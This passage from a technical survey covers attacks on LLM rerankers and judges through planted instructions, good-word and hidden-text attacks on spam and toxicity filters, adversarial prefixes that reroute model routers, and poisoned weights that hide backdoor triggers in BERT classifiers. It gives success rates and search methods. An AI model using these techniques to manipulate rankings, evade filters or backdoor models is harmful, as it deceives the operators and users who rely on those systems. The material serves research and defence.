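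Even so, instruction following is by far the most likely explanation. The orders don't contain the query, so word overlap with it can't be the cause. The two orders also share the marker, the heading and several words, including "relevant". If any of these were the cue, both orders should work about equally well, but in pairwise ranking Qwen3-1.7B chose the marked passage in 99.6% of trials with the order to find the marker and 3.3% with the order redefining relevance. The model may be able to follow the first order but not the second, which is more abstract. That can't fully explain the gap, because redefining relevance worked on the same model in 71% of setwise trials.

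Text that contains no instruction can also raise an item's rank in an LLM reranker. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, used models' weights to find 30 tokens of fairly natural text that would promote a product in a list of ten. The added text brought the product's average rank to between 2.4 and 5.3, depending on the model and the type of product, compared with 5.5 by chance. Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, trained an LLM to write fluent sentences that raise a page's rank, and these worked on LLM rerankers, cross-encoders and embedders.

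### Are larger models easier to command?

Qian and colleagues concluded that stronger models are more vulnerable. This is plausible, since a model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following planted ones. An early benchmark, *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), found the same pattern in text tasks, where models that users rated more highly were easier to hijack.

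In the table, the Gemma models mostly fit the claim, but the Qwen models fit it badly. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest, chose the marked passage in almost every pairwise trial with a replaced task. The average success rate across all pairwise and setwise conditions, including those with instructions at the start of a passage, was 70% for Qwen3-0.6B, 56% for Qwen3-1.7B and 89% for Qwen3-32B.

Gemma-3-1B's apparent safety is no reason to use it, because it can barely rank. Its nDCG@10 without any attack was 0.233, less than half of BM25's, because it often failed to give a valid answer. A model that can't follow the engineer's instruction is unlikely to follow an attacker's. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports a similar problem with models that read web pages. Many of the unsuccessful attacks in its tests failed because the model never produced a usable output.

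Yin and colleagues also point out that better rerankers lost more nDCG@10 under attack. Much of this is because they started with higher scores. When the attack replaced the task at the end of the passage, all six Qwen3 models finished between 0.137 and 0.179, regardless of their original scores. Results from the attack that redefined relevance are better evidence that better rerankers are more vulnerable, because Qwen3-14B finished at 0.180 and Qwen3-0.6B at 0.311.

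A test in the appendix of *The Ranking Blind Spot* gave the opposite result. Qian and colleagues took ten popular searches, fetched the top ten Google results for each and added an instruction to the page that the LLM had ranked last. The page moved an average of 2.1 to 4.7 places with Llama-3-8B and 0.8 to 2.3 places with Llama-3-70B, depending on how they worded the ranking prompt. Ten searches is a small sample, but the web pages were real and the larger model's ranking was clearly harder to change.

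Evidence from newer models also goes against a general rule. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, ran about 40,000 trials in which LLMs graded student and research papers, some with a planted instruction to give full marks. The instructions raised GPT-4o mini's grades by nearly 20 percentage points on average and had almost no effect on Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro was in between, with grades rising by more than 10 points when a long instruction was at the beginning or in the middle of a long paper. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) likewise found GPT-5.4 much more resistant than several other models.

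This is probably because some developers now train their models to ignore instructions inside documents. If so, models that follow instructions better should be more vulnerable, and models with this training less so, while size would matter only indirectly. But grading papers is a different task from ranking passages, and nobody seems to have tested Qian and colleagues' instructions on these newer models.

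### Why did Flan-T5 resist?

The two Flan-T5 models are instruction-tuned, but they mostly ignored the attacker's instruction and chose the marked passage in about 3% of trials. They do follow the engineer's instruction and, unlike Gemma-3-1B, are competent rerankers. Flan-T5-Large scored 0.660 without an attack, close to the 0.669 that Ebrahimi and colleagues got for it on the same queries.

Yin and colleagues' averages for this comparison need correcting because they cover different conditions for different models. Flan-T5 never produced a valid list in listwise ranking, with or without an attack, so its average covers only the eight pairwise and setwise conditions. The averages for Qwen and Gemma also include four listwise conditions, where the orders often worked less well. Two of those four use the corrected listwise order, which Yin and colleagues had said they would leave out. The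 last column below gives each model's average over the same eight conditions.

| Model | Published average (%) | Pairwise and setwise only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large (0.8B) | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0 | 70.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.5 | 56.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.8 | 45.9 |

Flan-T5 looks even more resistant after the correction. The instructions worked about 22 times as often on Qwen3-0.6B as on Flan-T5-Large, whereas the published averages suggest 16 times.

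One of the two explanations Yin and colleagues offer is that T5's encoder processes text in both directions, whereas a decoder may give too much weight to whatever comes last. Their results fit this poorly. Orders at the start of a passage worked on the decoder Qwen3-0.6B in 99.8% of pairwise trials with a replaced task, and Flan-T5 was itself more vulnerable to orders at the end in every pairwise and setwise condition.

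The other explanation is that T5's pretraining, in which it fills in missing spans, trains it to detect text that doesn't belong. But MonoT5-base had the same kind of pretraining and still responded strongly to planted prompt words, so this pretraining doesn't protect rerankers from planted words in general.

The experiment can't settle this, because Flan-T5 differs from Qwen and Gemma in more than architecture. It is also older, had different pretraining, and was instruction-tuned mostly on standard language tasks rather than conversations with an assistant. The planted orders address an assistant, which may be why they failed on Flan-T5, though nobody has tested this. A fair test would give an encoder-decoder and a decoder the same instruction tuning and run the same attack on both.

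Truncation probably doesn't explain why the instructions failed. Engineers often limit T5 inputs to 512 tokens, as Ebrahimi and colleagues did, which could cut off the end of a long passage. But Yin and colleagues allowed 8,000 tokens per document, and instructions at the start worked even less often than those at the end.

The change in Flan-T5-Large's rankings is a better clue. When every irrelevant passage began with an instruction, the model's nDCG@10 rose from 0.660 to between 0.681 and 0.685. The model apparently treated the instructions as clutter and ranked the irrelevant passages lower, much as stray sentences lowered the scores given by the rerankers that Tamber and Lin tested.

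This resistance may not extend beyond ranking. *Vocabulary Attack to Hijack Large Language Model Applications* (2024) found more successful attacks against a Flan model than against Llama 2, and attributes the difference to Llama 2's training as a chat model. Resistance to two planted instructions is not enough reason to choose Flan-T5 for security.

### One passage at a time

Pointwise rerankers score each document without its rivals, so an instruction to pick the marked passage makes little sense. An attacker can still insert an instruction to give the passage a high grade. Vo and colleagues tested this on LLM judges, alongside the pasted queries described earlier. An instruction in English raised the share of overrated passages from 22% to 69% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 54% for Qwen3-32B. Both increases were much larger than those from pasting the query.

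They also translated the order into seven other languages. Qwen3-32B overrated 62% of passages when the order was in Russian, 54% when it was in Vietnamese and 50% when it was in Arabic. These versions share almost no words with the English one, so the model was probably responding to the order's meaning. In Irish, the order did no better than a pasted query, perhaps because the model knows less Irish. GPT-OSS-20B responded strongly only to English and, to a lesser extent, Russian.

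Written instructions were easier to remove than pasted queries. With the PromptArmor filter, GPT-OSS-20B overrated 25% of passages attacked with the English instruction and Qwen3-32B overrated 30%, both close to the original rates.

Those judges are general-purpose LLMs, whereas a newer kind of pointwise reranker is a decoder LLM trained further for ranking alone. Qwen3-Reranker, for example, receives a query, a document and an instruction about what counts as a match, and may answer only "yes" or "no". *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) builds a defence on the 0.6B version, whose score is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". MonoT5 computes its score in much the same way but receives no written instruction. It is not known whether Qwen3-Reranker would also follow a command planted in a document, and nobody seems to have published a test that plants a command and then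 its opposite.

Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, generates no text. The engineer writes a question and the possible answers in plain language, and Jev returns a probability for each answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that Jev reranked about as well as GPT-4o-mini when they asked it for graded relevance.

Luo, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Nudge the Judge*, attacked 228 open-source applications that use Jev and changed the application's decision in 81.5% of 2,273 test cases. They then replayed the attacks on ten of the applications with other models in Jev's place. The average success rate was 79.8% for Jev and between 50.7% and 66.8% for nine LLMs, including 60.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol. Larger models did worse than smaller ones in the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and better in the Qwen2.5 family. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Jev because the attack program had refined its texts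 using Jev's responses.

A model that generates no text can clearly be steered, but these figures don't measure how often it follows instructions. Luo and colleagues mixed direct orders with forged approvals, slanted descriptions and selective omissions, and counted any change in the decision as a success. In one case, the planted text was an unrelated cafeteria menu, which raised a relevance score from 0.19 to 0.21, just over the application's threshold of 0.2.

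## Spam filters, toxicity classifiers and model routers

An attacker can fool a classifier just by moving a message's score across the decision threshold. The arithmetic for early spam filters is simple enough to do by hand.

### How innocent words outweigh spam words

A naive Bayes filter counts how often each word occurs in past spam and in past legitimate mail. It then treats the words of a new message as independent pieces of evidence, which is the naive part, and adds them up:

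$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid\text{message})}{P(\text{legit}\mid\text{message})}=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_{w}\log\frac{P(w\mid\text{spam})}{P(w\mid\text{legit})}$$

The result is the log-odds of spam. Zero means that the message is equally likely to be spam or legitimate, and a positive number means that spam is more likely. Suppose half of all mail is spam, so that the first term is zero, and take some invented word counts:

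| Word | Share of spam with the word | Share of legitimate mail with the word | Ratio | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 8% | 0.4% | 20 | +3.00 |
| claim | 6% | 1% | 6 | +1.79 |
| meeting | 0.5% | 5% | 1/10 | −2.30 |
| attached | 2% | 8% | 1/4 | −1.39 |
| Thursday | 0.5% | 4% | 1/8 | −2.08 |

A message with "claim" and "prize" scores 4.79, which means odds of 120 to 1, or a 99% probability, that it is spam. If the spammer adds "meeting", "attached" and "Thursday", the score drops to −0.98 and the probability to 27%, so a filter with a 50% threshold delivers the message even though it still offers a prize.

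A filter like this can't follow instructions. If a spammer writes "Mark this message as legitimate", the filter adds up the usual weights of the words, and the meaning of the sentence has no effect on the score. Negating the instruction with "not" changes the score only by that word's fixed weight, whatever the instruction was.

### Good-word attacks

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many innocent words a spammer would need to add to get a message past a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both kinds of filter add up word weights, but maximum entropy sets them by directly optimising how well they separate spam from legitimate mail. Both filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that Lowd and Meek attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes.

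The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through. The figures in brackets count the test messages the spammer has to send first.

| Choice of words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common words in ordinary English | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 |
| Words much more common in ordinary English than in spam | 112–257 | 149–735 |
| First words that work in tests on the filter | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
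| Best words found in tests on the filter | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The ranges come from four sources of ordinary English, including news articles and online discussions. Adding random dictionary words made things worse for the spammer, because so many spammers had already done this that such words had become evidence of spam.

The tests in the last two rows need only an account on the mail service. The spammer starts with one message that gets through and one that doesn't, and changes the first into the second one word at a time until the filter blocks it. This gives a message that the filter only just classifies as spam. The spammer then adds candidate words to it one by one, and any word that gets it delivered is a good word.

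The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail. But it gave some words much larger weights, and a spammer who found those words needed only nine of them to get spam past the filter.

Retraining was the only effective defence that Lowd and Meek found. Attacks using words from the tests cut the amount of spam blocked by 63–87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much spam as before. The spammer in this experiment didn't look for new words after the retraining, though, and Lowd and Meek say they can only hope that filters retrain faster than spammers search. (Retraining on incoming mail also lets spammers poison the training data.)

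### Neural filters and text that nobody sees

A neural filter's last layer also computes a weighted sum, but the numbers in that sum depend on context, so the network could in principle learn that a paragraph about a meeting has no bearing on the offer of a prize.

Padding emails with extra text still works against spam filters. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) compares several neural filters, all of which did well on unaltered mail. For three of the designs, adding whole sentences typical of legitimate mail or spam hurt performance more than changing characters or words.

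*An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) tested filters built on BERT and GPT-2 by adding "magic" words and sentences to emails. Placed at the start of an email, these could stop the filters from flagging any spam. The effect weakened as the added text moved towards the end, whereas position makes no difference to naive Bayes. The paper attributes this to early text affecting how the model processes what follows. This explanation fits GPT-2 better than BERT, which uses context from both directions.

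Recipients can see good words, which is a drawback for the spammer, but HTML email lets the spammer hide them. Setting the font size to zero or matching the text colour to the background makes the words invisible on screen but leaves them in the source code that the filter processes. Security companies call this hidden text salting.

Hidden text salting is common in real mail. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) found meaningful hidden text, often copied from legitimate sources, in 59 of 386 phishing emails. *Too salty to handle* (Cisco Talos, 2025) describes examples from more than a year of monitoring, including an English phishing email whose hidden French words confused Microsoft's language detection. Hidden content was far more common in spam than in legitimate mail, though companies also hide parts of an email to fit different screen sizes. *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses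 Text Salting* (Underhill, July 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had identified more than a million phishing emails salted to mislead AI-based filters.

Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, describe two cases. A fake cloud-storage renewal notice contained, in font size zero, the small print of a real Adidas newsletter about an April 2026 sale. A fake health insurance email contained a scene from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. Both are good-word attacks that use whole paragraphs. Bertiger and Wescott call them indirect prompt injection, but neither text contains an instruction. Orders such as "ignore previous instructions" make up less than 1% of what the company sees. Sublime's filter caught both emails, but a vendor is unlikely to publicise attacks that its filter missed.

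Other spammers hide the words that filters look for. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, describe phishing emails that split telltale words with invisible characters, so a filter looking for "funding" finds only fragments. These characters were already known as a way to hide instructions to AI models. The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026) reports that Microsoft was looking for such instructions when it found the campaign, and that its detections rose from about 21,000 on February 8 to over 1.3 million the next day. According to BugsToday's *Phishers Are Hiding Inside Text You Can't See* (2026), the campaign peaked at 2.37 million messages in a day, and other checks, such as sender reputation and link analysis, still caught more than 99%. If that rate held on the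 peak day, up to about 24,000 messages got through.

Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports on phishing emails that contain hidden instructions for AI assistants. The instructions are meant for the assistant that handles a person's mail, not for a filter that only labels it. The assistant generates text and may well follow them.

### When the filter is a large language model

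An LLM prompted to classify a message could in principle be misled by false evidence in the message or follow an instruction in it. Cisco Talos gave GPT-4o mini the source code of a phishing email, and the model labelled the email's purpose "Request Action". When hidden text was added, the label changed to "Schedule Meeting". This is a single example, and the attack would have failed if the filter had removed invisible text first.

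Better figures exist for program code than for email. In March 2026, the internet company Cloudflare found a script on its platform with thousands of lines of notices meant to persuade an AI reviewer that the code was harmless. For Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), researchers planted such notices in 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive and asked seven LLMs to classify them.

With 20 notices, one of the smaller models flagged 67% of the scripts, down from 90%. Larger amounts tended to raise the flag rate instead, and when notices made up more than a quarter of a file, the models flagged 99%. If the models were simply following the notices, adding more shouldn't have had this effect. They seem to have treated the notices as evidence that helped the attacker in small amounts but counted against the attacker in large amounts.

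The size of the script mattered more than the notices. The models flagged nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12–18% of those over 3 megabytes, where harmless library code surrounded the malicious part. This resembles a good-word attack, with code in place of words. Cloudflare also found that detection fell from an average of 67% to 53% when notices made up less than 1% of a file, but file size may partly explain the drop, since such files tend to be large and the models often missed large files anyway.

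### Misspelling an insult

In February 2017, Google and its Jigsaw unit launched Perspective, which scores comments by how toxic they are, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. That same month, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine sample comments from its website and changed the spelling of the offensive words by hand until the scores dropped (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*).

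The scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%. Swapping two letters in "stupid" lowered the score of "It's stupid and wrong" from 89% to 17%. Adding "not" had much less effect, and "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 83%. All nine negated comments scored at least 65%.

A classifier that summed word weights would give both results. Misspelling an insult removes most of its weight, while "not" has only a small weight and doesn't reverse the weight of the next word. Perspective's model was more complex than naive Bayes but behaved much like it on these comments.

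Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tested automatic attacks on seven hate-speech classifiers. Five used whole words as input and two used short strings of characters. The table shows F1 scores for three of the seven. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hate speech a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Change to the comment | Character-based (logistic regression) | Word-based (LSTM) | Word-based (CNN+GRU, trained on the same data as the LSTM) |
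|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Typos | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| All spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10–50 common English words added | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| 10–50 words from non-hateful training comments added | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Removing the spaces from a comment turns it into one long unknown word, which leaves a word-based classifier with no evidence, although a person can still work out what it says.

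The attack in the title removes the spaces and adds the word "love". It lowered the scores of all five word-based classifiers to 0.01 or less, but removing the spaces alone had the same effect, so adding "love" could barely lower them further. On the character-based classifiers, adding "love" lowered the score by only 0.01–0.02 more than removing the spaces did. The rows for added words are better evidence that innocent words can hide hateful ones.

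Gröndahl and colleagues also tried the combined attack on Perspective with the nine comments from 2017. Scores fell from at least 0.88 to at most 0.37, but they didn't report scores for the attack without "love", so we can't tell how much the word contributed.

They point out that detecting hate speech differs from most classification tasks. Adding a hateful sentence to a friendly comment makes the comment hateful, but adding friendly words to a hateful comment doesn't make it harmless. A classifier that adds up evidence treats the two cases alike. Training on padded comments fixed much of the problem, bringing the LSTM back to 0.68–0.69, for example. None of these attacks used added text that contained instructions for the classifier.

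### What became of Perspective

Google had improved Perspective by 2018. When Gröndahl and colleagues repeated the misspellings from 2017, the comments scored between 0.38 and 0.94, compared with 0.02–0.20 the year before. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) also reports large improvements and describes the opposite error, in which early versions gave high scores to harmless comments that mentioned a religion, race or gender. Most training comments with such words were toxic, so the model had learned to treat the words as signs of toxicity.

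Google updated the model again in 2022. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, then tested it on a new set of difficult comments and still found serious shortcomings in several categories of toxic language.

The most recent evaluation, *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), studies negated toxic phrases and reports that Perspective has not significantly improved since Hosseini and colleagues' paper. The 2018 results contradict this for spelling, but it may be true for negation. *Not-in-Perspective* also cites Google's advice against using Perspective for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors."

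Google is closing Perspective API. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the last day is December 31, 2026, and Google will not directly help users move to a replacement. Websites that relied on it will have to choose another classifier, and these results are weak evidence of how well that classifier will handle adversarial text. Guard models, which screen chatbot inputs and outputs, can also make mistakes on such text.

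### One phrase for every input

Hosseini and colleagues had to find a new misspelling for each insult. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short phrase that would give almost any text the attacker's chosen label. If $f$ is the classifier, $X$ a set of sample texts and $\tilde y$ the chosen label, they want the trigger $\mathbf{t}$ that minimises

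$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathcal{L}\big(\tilde y,\ f(\mathbf{t};x)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{t};x$ is the text with the trigger in front and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the classifier gives the attacker's label. The search is a version of HotFlip that averages the gradient over a batch of texts, much as later attacks on embedders averaged over queries. It needs the weights, but anyone can then use the finished trigger without them.

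Wallace and colleagues searched for trigger words that would make a sentiment classifier misjudge positive film reviews, excluding words that express an opinion, such as "awful". A one-word trigger cut the classifier's accuracy on these reviews from 86.2% to 46%. A trigger of three unrelated words cut it to 29.1%, and one of ten words cut it to 13%.

In a second test, Wallace and colleagues used classifiers that decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They put the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence. On pairs where the second sentence did follow, accuracy fell from about 90% to 0.5% or less with all three models. One of the three had not been used to find the trigger, so the trigger transferred, unlike almost all passages that researchers have optimised against embedders.

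The likely reason is that the models shared training data. Wallace and colleagues measured how strongly each word goes with each label, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,y)=\log\frac{P(w\mid y)}{P(w)}$$

"Nobody" had the highest PMI of any word with the label "contradiction". PMI is closely related to the spam filter's arithmetic, because naive Bayes weights a word by $\mathrm{PMI}(w,\text{spam})-\mathrm{PMI}(w,\text{legit})$. An attacker can skip the search and pick high-PMI words from the training data. Adding "no" cut one model's accuracy to 2.3%, and adding "tv" cut it to 1.5%.

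"Nobody" has a negative meaning, so one could argue that the model responded sensibly to it, but that argument doesn't work for "tv". Still, adding any word may mean that the second sentence no longer strictly follows from the first, so a small part of the drop could be legitimate.

Learned associations don't explain every trigger. Wallace and colleagues also attacked a sentiment classifier that builds its representation of each word from characters, and four characters of gibberish cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%. The training data is very unlikely to have taught the model that this string is negative, so a numerical weakness is the better explanation. Both kinds of trigger change the classifier's output without giving it an instruction.

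The first triggers were easy to spot because they made no sense. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced effective triggers that look natural to people. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) also aims for natural-looking triggers, and retrains classifiers on them as a defence.

### Routers and the price of a question

A router is a classifier that decides which language model answers a query. The shop from earlier might send "What time do you close?" to a cheap model and a complicated warranty question to an expensive one. The router gives each query a difficulty score $S(x)$ and sends the query to the expensive model if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. The operator sets $\tau$ so that only a certain share of queries, say half, goes to the expensive model.

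A customer may want to get around this to receive better answers for the same price, and someone hostile may want to run up the shop's bill. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, attacked four open-source routers that judge difficulty in different ways:

- The similarity router compares the query's embedding with those of past queries for which people had compared the models' answers.
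- The matrix-factorisation router computes a score for each model from the query's embedding.
- The BERT router predicts which model would give the better answer.
- The LLM router is an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with further training in grading difficulty from 1 to 5.

The attack puts ten tokens in front of the query. The search for these tokens starts with ten identical ones. It then picks a position at random, tries 32 random replacements there and keeps the one with the highest score, repeating this step up to 100 times. It needs only the router's scores, not its gradients. It also runs without a query, so the attacker can use the same prefix for every query. The search took between 6 and 31 minutes on average, depending on the router.

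Shafran and colleagues compared these prefixes with random tokens and with written instructions telling the router to treat the query as complex and get a high-quality answer. They tested four wordings of the instructions, two of their own, one by Gemini and one by GPT-4o. The table shows the results on school maths problems, with ranges covering the four wordings. "Up" is the percentage of queries normally sent to the cheap model that moved to the expensive one, and "down" is the reverse.

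| Router | Optimised prefix, up | Random tokens, up | Written order, up | Written order, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 98 | 58 | 4–6 | 46–77 |
| Matrix factorisation | 100 | 34 | 0 | 100 |
| BERT | 100 | 37 | 0–98 | 0–95 |
| LLM | 94 | 41 | 2–9 | 9–43 |

The optimised prefixes worked almost every time, while the instructions mostly failed or had the opposite effect. With the matrix-factorisation router, an instruction to use the expensive model sent every query to the cheap one.

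The BERT router gives the clearest evidence that the routers weren't acting on the instructions in the text. Gemini's wording moved 98% of the queries that would have gone to the cheaper model up to the more expensive one, and moved none down. GPT-4o's wording moved none up, and moved 95% of the queries that would have gone to the more expensive model down. Both wordings made the same request, so the router must have been responding to something other than the request's meaning.

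The LLM router had the best chance of following an order because it is a language model, but random tokens made it switch queries to the more expensive model far more often than any of the orders did. Orders worked better on a set of open-ended questions, where all four wordings made the similarity router switch every query that it would otherwise have sent to the cheaper model. Random tokens had the same effect in 97% of cases there, so this result doesn't show that the router responded to the meaning of the orders.

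Strange text seems to raise the routers' estimates of a query's difficulty. Shafran and colleagues also searched for prefixes that would lower the score, and these worked to some extent on three of the routers. On the LLM router, however, they still moved 21–55% of the queries normally sent to the cheaper model up to the expensive one, depending on the question set, and moved at most 5% of the expensive model's queries down. A shared cue would also explain why a prefix optimised against one router often works on another, where such prefixes moved about 70% of the cheaper model's queries up on average. *RerouteGuard* (2026) tested three attacks on four routers and found an average success rate above 80%. It likewise concludes that the prefixes often work by making a query appear complex.

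How much the attack costs the operator depends on how many queries normally go to the expensive model. Call that share $s$, and let $c_s$ and $c_w$ be the prices per query of the strong, expensive model and the weak, cheap one. If an attack sends everything to the strong model, the bill grows by a factor of

$$\frac{c_s}{s\,c_s+(1-s)\,c_w}<\frac{1}{s}$$

Operators who save the most by routing therefore have the most to lose. If the answers stay the same length, an operator who already sends half of the queries to the expensive model can pay at most twice as much, while one who sends 4% there could pay up to 25 times as much.

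Tests on commercial routers fit this pattern. Shafran and colleagues used the prefixes from the open-source routers, without knowing how the commercial ones worked. Unify was set to send 49% of queries to GPT-4o. The prefixes moved 79–91% of the remaining queries to GPT-4o as well, which raised the cost by a factor of 1.7. OpenRouter normally sent 4% of queries to GPT-4o and the rest to a cheaper Llama model. Nine of the 40 prefixes made it send everything to GPT-4o, which raised the cost of 72 queries from $0.03 to $0.25. The other 31 had no effect. NotDiamond already sent 82% of queries to the expensive model, and the prefixes moved only 15–21% of the rest to it.

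The prefix rarely makes the answer worse, because the language model that answers usually ignores it. With one pair of open models, the share of the maths problems answered correctly rose from 44–50% to 63–67%, because more of them reached the better model.

A perplexity filter catches the basic version of the attack. For the similarity router, it detected 97% of the altered queries and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. But an attacker can search for a prefix that also keeps perplexity low. Shafran and colleagues tested one such prefix, and at the same threshold the filter caught none of the queries that contained it. *RerouteGuard* trains a detector on examples of the attack. The detector caught almost all altered queries and flagged fewer than 4% of normal ones, but an attacker could try to optimise against it too. Shafran and colleagues also suggest watching for users whose queries go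 to the expensive model unusually often. This requires no analysis of the text, but an attacker can get around it by opening new accounts.

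## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

The attacks described so far leave the model's weights unchanged. Training-data poisoning changes them, and so affects how the model scores everyone's text. Some models aren't hard to poison, because many spam filters retrain on incoming mail and developers collect training text from websites where anyone can post. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues report in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) that spammers have already tried crude versions of this attack on Gmail's filter.

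Some attackers want to make a model useless. Others want it to work normally until a particular word or pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. Security researchers call such a hidden trigger a backdoor. It is hard to notice because the model still does well on ordinary tests.

### Ruining a spam filter

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads. In their dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The recipient correctly marks them as spam, so the filter learns that ordinary words are signs of spam and starts to block legitimate mail.

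SpamBayes gives each word $w$ the score

$$P_S(w)=\frac{s_w}{s_w+h_w}$$

where $s_w$ is the share of spam that contains the word and $h_w$ is the share of legitimate mail that does. It moves the scores of words it has rarely seen towards a default value, then combines up to 150 of the most telling words into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, a message above 0.9 is spam, one at 0.15 or below is legitimate, and anything in between is "unsure".

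Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "gasket" appears in 20 of the legitimate ones and in no spam, so its spam score is 0. After the filter trains on 101 dictionary messages as spam, "gasket" appears in 2% of spam and 0.4% of legitimate mail, and its score is 0.83. The score of a common word rises less. If "meeting" initially appears in 5% of legitimate mail and 0.5% of spam, its score rises only from 0.09 to 0.33.

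The spam filter SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail when its training set of 10,000 messages included 101 attack messages. The attack used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups. An attack using an English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because the dictionary lacked slang and common misspellings.

The 1% figure understates the attack because the messages were very long. At 2% of the training set, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail combined, so at 1% they made up about three-quarters of the text that the filter learned from.

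Nelson and colleagues also tested a focused attack, in which a company tries to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. The company sends spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the competitor's name and products. With 300 such messages added to a training set of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words in the target message was enough to change its classification in 60% of cases. That result comes from only 20 target messages.

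### Triggers that survive fine-tuning

Most developers download pretrained language model weights and fine-tune them on their own examples instead of training a model from scratch. An attacker can exploit this by publishing weights that already contain a trigger, though the victim's fine-tuning may erase it.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, found a way to make triggers last. Let $\mathcal{L}_P$ be the attacker's loss, which is small when texts with the trigger get the attacker's label, and $\mathcal{L}_{FT}$ the victim's fine-tuning loss. One step of fine-tuning with learning rate $\eta$ changes the attacker's loss by roughly

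$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_P\approx-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_P\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative, and the attacker's loss rises and the trigger weakens. Kurita and colleagues therefore added a penalty for negative dot products when they trained the poisoned weights. They also replaced the trigger's word vector with the average vector of ten words that strongly suggest the target label, such as "great" for a positive review. Their triggers were rare two-letter strings that hardly ever appear in ordinary fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning barely changes their vectors.

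They tested the method on three BERT classifiers, for sentiment, toxicity and spam. The label flip rate is the share of negative, toxic or spam texts that the classifier gives the opposite label when they contain the trigger. In the rows marked "similar", the attacker had data for the same task but from a different source than the victim's. The last column gives accuracy for sentiment, and F1 multiplied by 100 for toxicity and spam.

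| Task | Attacker's data | Flip rate, normal weights (%) | Flip rate, poisoned weights (%) | Score on ordinary text, normal → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Victim's | 4.2 | 100 | 92.9 → 92.3 |
| Sentiment | Similar | 4.2 | 100 | 92.9 → 92.2–92.4 |
| Toxicity | Victim's | 7.3 | 100 | 80.2 → 79.3 |
| Toxicity | Similar | 7.3 | 96.7–100 | 80.2 → 80.7–80.9 |
| Spam | Victim's | 0.4 | 57.8 | 99.0 → 98.8 |
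| Spam | Similar | 0.4 | 60.5 | 99.0 → 68.8 |

The attack on spam filters was much weaker, even with 30 triggers in each email. Kurita and colleagues suggest that the triggers have to outweigh the many clear signs that an email is spam. When the attacker had only similar data, the filter also classified email without triggers so poorly that its owner would probably notice.

Kurita and colleagues also used the names of five technology companies as triggers. The poisoned model classified every negative review that mentioned one as positive. With triggers like these, the attacker doesn't have to write anything after publishing the weights, because ordinary customers include the names in their reviews.

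### Poison that never mentions its trigger

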